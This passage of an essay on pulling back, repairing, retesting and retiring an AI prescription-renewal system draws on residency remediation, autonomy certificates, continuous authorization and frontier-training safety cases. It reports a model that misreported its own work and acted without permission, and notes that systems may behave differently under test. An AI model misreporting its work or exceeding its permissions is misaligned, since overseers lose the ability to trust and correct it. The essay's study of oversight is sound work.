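The month makes a large difference and the version almost none, so the fault is in the inputs. The repair is to fix the feed and send any renewal with a missing kidney result to a pharmacist. Reinstalling the old version would have left the fault in place, and it would have made things worse if the manager had then assumed the problem was solved and restored the system's autonomy.

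This experiment works only if the clinics keep each request exactly as the system received it and the supplier still offers the old version. Some models also give different answers to the same request, so each request may need several runs.

Sometimes there is no earlier version to go back to. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) gives the example of a trading agent tested under certain assumptions about how much prices move and how easily assets sell. A severe market disruption makes those assumptions false, even though the agent hasn't changed. The sensible response is to lower the agent's limits or require a person's approval until the market settles or new tests cover the new conditions.

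An operator can repair a permission by reducing the system's agency or its autonomy. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) separates an agent's agency, which depends on the tools it can use, from its autonomy, which is how far its designers let it work without a user's involvement. If the renewal system has been editing patients' records when it only needed to read them, requiring a pharmacist to approve each edit would reduce its autonomy, while removing the editing tool would reduce its agency. Removing the tool is better here, because nobody needs the edits and a tired pharmacist might approve one.

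### What carries over from human remediation

Brennan and colleagues describe doctors who come to trust the people helping them, gain insight into the problem, find the motivation to change and then practise. Most of this has no clear counterpart in an AI system. A model's explanation of its own mistake may be convincing but wrong, and writing it doesn't make the next renewal safer. Motivation doesn't carry over either. Shajari points out that agents don't respond to career or reputational incentives, or face penalties, as employees do. Putting an AI system on probation would therefore add nothing to the conditions and deadline in its repair plan.

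Stigma matters because it affects the people around the system. The supplier, for example, may play down a fault for fear of losing the contract, so the clinics should make it normal to report faults.

Engineers can do something fairly close to targeted practice by retraining a model on thousands of examples of the kind it gets wrong, much as Dr. Moran worked through 15 cases chosen for her particular weakness. They can then install the repaired model at all 40 clinics at once, whereas Dr. Moran's practice improves only her own work.

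A resident who learns that she missed a clot will probably think of clots the next day. Many AI systems would repeat their mistake, because when a pharmacist corrects a prescription renewal, the correction changes only that renewal, not the model. Somebody has to collect the corrections and use them to change the instructions, the inputs or the model.

Independent reassessment matters at least as much for an AI system as for a resident. Engineers may keep adjusting the system until it passes the 50 cases that exposed the fault, without fixing the fault itself. The final test should therefore use cases the engineers have never seen.

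In *Entrustment and EPAs for Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, Gin, O'Sullivan, ten Cate and other medical educators propose applying entrustment to AI tools that do educational work, such as screening medical school applications. They would judge a tool on ability, integrity (transparency and honesty) and benevolence (alignment with ethical principles). These criteria don't include humility, which ten Cate expects of residents, but it is worth testing. To test it, the clinics could count how many of the system's wrong renewals it had flagged as doubtful before a pharmacist saw them.

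### Whether retraining removes a fault

Retraining is the riskiest repair because the same internal numbers produce all of a model's answers. Changing them to fix kidney doses can also change its answers about asthma inhalers.

Developers' recent experience gives only indirect evidence of how often this happens. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, a post by the blogger thezvi, quotes a Wall Street Journal interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, about why the company shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. The model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done, and more likely to push ahead without asking permission. Both changes matter a great deal for autonomy, but the interview doesn't show which part of the model's training caused them.

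OpenAI hoped to continue training from the same base model, and it released GPT-6.2 Astra seven weeks later. The company evidently judged that model good enough, but the release doesn't show whether it had removed the two faults or only reduced them. Anthropic's two newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 in the simulated incident, but neither was a repaired Mythos 5, so that comparison can't show what retraining alone achieves.

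Repairs outside the model can have side effects too. Shajari cites research which found that when agents keep adapting the software around the model, such as their instructions and memory, the changes can cause a form of forgetting.

The clinics can look for side effects by testing the work that was going well. Suppose that 20% of renewals depend on kidney function and the model gets 14% of them wrong, against 1.5% of the rest. After retraining, it gets 2% of the kidney renewals wrong and 3% of the rest:

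Before: 0.20 × 14% + 0.80 × 1.5% = 4.0%

After: 0.20 × 2% + 0.80 × 3% = 2.8%

The overall rate has improved and the original fault has nearly gone, but four-fifths of renewals are now twice as likely to be wrong. Unless the clinics report the two groups separately, they will count this as a success. It makes sense to first try the repairs whose effects are easiest to predict, such as fixing a feed, removing a tool or adding a fixed rule, and to retrain only if those don't work.

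### How many clean cases are enough

Before the clinics give autonomy back, they need evidence that the repaired system is safe enough. Suppose they want the rate of serious errors, those that could harm a patient, to be below 1%. They can't set the same limit for all corrections, because pharmacists corrected 4% of renewals even when the system was working normally, many of them presumably for minor reasons.

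If the true rate were exactly 1%, each renewal would have a 99% chance of being free of serious error, and the chance of *n* clean renewals in a row would be 0.99^*n*. The clinics want this chance to be 5% or less:

0.99^*n* ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1

So they need 299 consecutive renewals without a serious error to be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%, meaning that a system with a rate of 1% or more would pass this test at most 5% of the time. The 40 clinics together send 2,000 renewals a week, so this takes less than a working day. If the clinics had withdrawn only the kidney renewals, it would take about four days. A single clinic testing on its own ten kidney renewals a week would need 30 weeks.

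The calculation depends on several assumptions:

- The cases resemble the system's future work. A test in July may include few of winter's antibiotics.
- Errors are independent. If one faulty feed could spoil a whole morning's renewals, 299 cases from one good morning show much less than 299 spread over a month.
- The reviewer catches every error. If pharmacists catch only half, the clinics need 598 clean cases.
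- Nobody changes the model, its instructions or its tools during the test.
- The clinics decide in advance which 299 cases count.

The last assumption is easy to break by accident. If the clinics wait for 299 renewals in a row without an error, a system with a 1% error rate will produce such a run after about 1,900 renewals on average, which is less than a week's work.

The test is also hard on good systems. One with a serious error rate of 0.5%, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of getting through 299 cases without an error. A longer test that allows a few errors is much fairer:

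| Cases | Serious errors allowed | Passes if the true rate is 1% | Passes if it is 0.5% | Passes if it is 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 299 | 0 | 5% | 22% | 74% |
| 628 | 2 | 5% | 39% | 97% |
| 2,000 | 12 | 4% | 79% | over 99% |

The clinics should probably choose the longest test, since it needs only one week of renewals that pharmacists are approving anyway. A system may also behave differently in a test than in ordinary use, which is a good reason to rely on real renewals as far as possible.

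Counting clean cases doesn't work for rare, grave errors. Suppose one renewal in 100,000 would kill a patient. The clinics would see about one such death a year, and they would need almost 300,000 clean renewals, or nearly three years' work, to be 95% confident that the rate was below one in 100,000. A perfect record over 2,000 cases gives very little evidence about such an error.

For these errors, the clinics have to test the dangerous situation itself. They can invent 3,000 patients who request a drug to which they have a recorded allergy, and see whether the system ever renews it. If it never does, they can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than one such allergy in 1,000. If one real request in 200 involves a recorded allergy, that means fewer than one such error in 200,000 requests. This assumes that the invented cases are as difficult as real ones, and the test covers only dangers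 that somebody has thought of. A separate, simple program that blocks any renewal matching a recorded allergy is better still, because it doesn't depend on the model.

### New versions and old records

A resident who passed in February is more or less the same doctor in March, so her record remains informative. But a new model version may be a different system, and the 299 cases are evidence about the next renewal only if the same system handles it. Even a minor version update can change a model's behavior. GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than its predecessor on honesty and on staying within its permissions.

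Shajari distinguishes between whether an evaluation is valid and whether it is applicable. An evaluation of version 17 remains valid, in that nobody faked it and it hasn't expired, but it may not apply to version 18. If the clinics keep only the system's name and its long record of clean renewals, they will lose this distinction.

Starting again needn't take much staff time. The clinics can run the new version silently beside the old one for a week and compare their answers. If the two disagree on 60 of 2,000 renewals, checking those 60 takes pharmacists about five hours. Where the versions agree, the new one adds no errors, and pharmacists can still use the later check to correct errors that both versions make.

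Evidence of faults should carry over, though. If version 17 ignored blank kidney results, version 18 should have to handle them correctly before it renews anything alone. Otherwise a supplier could clear a bad record by releasing an update.

### Autonomy certificates

The people who repaired the system shouldn't be the only ones to decide that it is ready. Feng and colleagues propose that an outside body, such as a government agency, a nonprofit like METR or a company, issue autonomy certificates. A certificate states the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate, given its model, instructions and tools and the setting in which it works. There are five levels, named after the user's role:

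| Level | User's role | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user does the planning and calls on the agent for help |
| 2 | Collaborator | They share the work, and the user can take over at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent leads and asks for the user's advice |
| 4 | Approver | The agent asks only when it gets stuck or an action is consequential |
| 5 | Observer | The user can watch the agent and switch it off |

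To get a certificate, the developer submits the agent and an "autonomy case", a written argument with evidence that the agent behaves at a given level and no higher. The outside body runs its own private tests, then issues the certificate or asks for changes. If the model, the tools or the setting changes, the developer must reapply, though minor updates could go through faster.

Feng and colleagues suggest testing an agent first with no human help, then adding more in each round until its results pass a set threshold. The least help it needs to pass determines its autonomy level. That level therefore depends partly on how good the agent is at the tasks, even though the proposal is meant to separate capability from autonomy.

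Nobody has tested the scheme, and it has several weaknesses. A certificate describes how much an agent involves its user, and an agent can ask permission to do something seriously harmful. Feng and colleagues point out that if a level 4 agent needs only a simple approval to do what a level 5 agent does alone, the risks are similar. They also worry about users who approve without thinking, and list preventing this as an open question. The renewal system would be at level 4 under prior approval, and its certificate would be the same whether or not the pharmacists read what they approved.

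The fast route for minor updates would also need someone to decide which updates are minor, and thorough testing is slow. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, describes an assessment of OpenAI's models by Apollo Research, which tests for deceptive behavior. The assessment will take six people four months. When OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, the model's predecessor was less than a month old.

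Apollo's agreement also shows how much an outside body depends on the developer. OpenAI may ask it to redact confidential evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo may tell readers when these limits affect its conclusions, which is better than saying nothing, but readers still can't check the conclusions themselves.

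### Permission that lasts as long as its evidence

A certificate stays in force until someone notices that it no longer applies. Shajari's preprint, from November 2026, makes permission depend on evidence continuously. The organization sets a ceiling on what the agent may ever do. Below that ceiling, the agent's current authority depends on evidence such as tests and monitoring, and a piece of evidence *e* counts at time *t* only if

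Valid(*e*, *t*) and Applicable(*e*, *X*ₜ)

where *X*ₜ is the current state of the agent and its surroundings. When the state changes, the software works out which evidence relied on the old conditions, and which permissions relied on that evidence. It then reduces those permissions, and can restore them once new evidence arrives.

In the clinics' case, the evidence for unsupervised kidney renewals would apply only while kidney results arrived as numbers. When the laboratory began sending blanks, the renewals would return to prior approval on the first morning. If the clinics had relied on a limit on corrections instead, they would have had to wait for enough errors to add up.

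Each change in authority also gets a new number, so that an approval made before the change can't take effect after it. If the system approved a renewal under number 41 and the number changed to 42 while the renewal was still queued, the software would reject the approval and require a new decision.

This works only if someone has written down the right conditions. If nobody listed the format of kidney results, the software would not flag the blanks. It also can't recall a renewal that has already gone to an outside pharmacy. A system with dozens of conditions might lose permissions so often that staff start to loosen them. So far, Shajari, an independent researcher, has tested the idea only on a prototype that trades with a simulated broker. The tests show that the software follows its rules in that setting, but not that the rules would prevent harm in a clinic.

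In residency, the expiry dates that Jonker describes end an entrustment after a period without practice. Shajari's proposal is stricter because an agent's permission can lapse even while the agent is using it every day.

### Safety cases before training continues

Developers have to decide whether to resume training as well as whether to release a model. On 28 September 2026, while its main training was paused, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to write structured safety documentation, ideally a safety case, before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) define safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context, and note that safety-critical industries have long used them.

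The fullest account of the guidelines comes from 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*. The case has to cover how training avoids rewarding bad behavior, how the developer contains the model and how it monitors the model. Then:

1. Someone from another team writes a dissent, looking for holes in the case and giving an independent estimate of the risk. The training team has to answer it.
2. Senior leaders review the case, including a head or vice president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Each can veto the run.
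3. If a new problem, such as a security hole, might undermine the case, the developer carries out a plan to pause all the affected runs.
4. After a serious incident, researchers look for the root cause by experiment, and the company publishes what they found.

The September guidelines covered only reinforcement learning, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. By November, every research task in which a model acted as an agent needed an approved safety case, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that a model now needs one safety review to move from research to staff use, and another to move from staff use to the public.

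The written dissent is the best idea here, and residency programs could also use it. If a competency committee has spent a year hoping a resident will improve, it would benefit from assigning a colleague to argue that she hasn't improved.

OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. Aircraft engineers know a lot about how metal fails, but each more capable model may behave in ways nobody has seen before. thezvi thinks following the whole list would be far better than current practice, but wouldn't amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. He distrusts listing risks one by one, presumably because a list can leave one out. He also wants a blocked attempt to do harm to count as an incident, as the clinics count serious errors that a pharmacist catches.

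Everyone with a veto works for the company that wants the run to go ahead. The guidelines give internal oversight bodies and auditors access to the safety case, but no outsider has to agree. David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports behind 12 OpenAI launches before he quit, thinks the problem is culture rather than a missing rule, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*. A rushed team can fill in a safety case carelessly, just as a busy director can write "read more" in a remediation plan.

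OpenAI has since proposed that companies prove their safeguards are adequate whenever a model is about to cross a set capability threshold. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that the proposal doesn't specify who would enforce this. The thresholds would be based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. OpenAI's published perplexity values come from its internal code, so outsiders can't verify them.

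### When to stop trying

Some residents never reach the standard, and some AI systems won't either. An operator can repair and retest a system indefinitely, but each test gives an unsafe system another chance to pass by luck. A system with a 1% rate of serious errors has a 5% chance of getting through 299 cases without one, a 14% chance of passing at least one of three attempts, and a 40% chance of passing at least one of ten. The clinics could allow two attempts for the same fault, and a third only if the engineers have found a different cause. After that, they would retire the system from that kind of renewal. With the 299-case test, this limit would also retire many good systems, which is another reason to prefer the longer test.

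Before retiring the system altogether, the clinics should compare it with the pharmacists who would take over its work. They can use the five renewals a week that each pharmacist already does from scratch. If pharmacists make serious errors in 1.5% of those and the system does in 1.2%, retiring it would probably harm more patients than keeping it, even though it failed its test.

A record of the faults should follow the system. If the clinics quietly cancel their contract, the supplier can sell the same model to other clinics without disclosing the faults, much as a resident can move on with a reference that confirms only the dates of training. The record should state which version failed, on what work, what repairs the engineers tried and how the system did afterwards. The supplier should be able to add a reply, and the record and reply should both go to other users of the same model and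 to any regulator.

An AI system's output can also affect other AI systems. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* reports that OpenAI's guidelines call for developers to be able to trace every later use of a misaligned model's output, for example as training data or as grades for another model, so that they can undo its effects. The clinics have a similar but simpler task. They should review the kidney renewals that the system sent out before anyone noticed the fault, because some patients may still be taking the wrong dose.

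An AI system doesn't need an appeal, but retiring one could harm patients who get their blood pressure tablets the same day, or a small clinic that has let its second pharmacist go. The clinics should hear from those affected before a permanent retirement. They know things the error rate doesn't measure, such as how many people stop taking their tablets when a renewal takes a week. The hearing shouldn't delay a restriction that protects patients or give users a veto over safety. It should mainly settle how long the changeover takes, who covers the work and which patients come first.

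### The whole procedure

In the specification below, "borrowed" marks steps that resemble what residency programs already do or that medical educators recommend. "New" marks steps that AI systems make possible or necessary, including some that airlines or hospitals use for fully qualified staff.

| Stage | What the operator does | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Lists in advance the errors and correction rates that will end unsupervised work | New |
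| Trigger | Lets any reviewer order closer supervision at every site, without proving whose fault it is | New |
| Restriction | Protects people first and looks for the cause afterwards | Borrowed |
| Restriction | Restricts every kind of work the fault could affect, and leaves the rest alone | Borrowed |
| Restriction | Tells everyone who works with the system what it may now do | Borrowed |
| Restriction | Cuts the volume of work if there are too few people to approve it carefully | New |
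| Diagnosis | Considers the workplace and the reviewers as well as the system | Borrowed |
| Diagnosis | Reruns stored requests, changing one thing at a time | New |
| Repair | Writes down the fault with dated examples, the repair, the deadline, the standard and the consequence of missing it | Borrowed |
| Repair | Retests the work that was going well, and reports it separately | New |
| Retest | Uses unseen cases, and judges who took no part in the repair | Borrowed |
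| Retest | Fixes the number of cases and the errors allowed before starting, such as 12 serious errors in 2,000 | New |
| Retest | Tests rare, grave errors with invented cases, and blocks them with a separate program where possible | New |
| Retest | Gives each new version its own record, and tests it on every old fault | New |
| Sign-off | Asks someone with no stake in the system to approve its return | Borrowed |
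| Sign-off | Has a colleague write the case against | New |
| Return | Restores one kind of work at a time, and keeps checking afterwards | Borrowed |
| Return | Ends the permission when the evidence behind it stops applying | New |
| Retirement | Stops after two failed retests for the same fault, unless there is a new diagnosis | Borrowed |
| Retirement | Compares the system's errors with those of the people who would replace it | New |
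| Retirement | Hears from the people who depend on the system | New |
| Retirement | Sends the record to the supplier, other users and any regulator, with the supplier's reply | Borrowed |
| Retirement | Rechecks the work that the system did before anyone noticed the fault | New |
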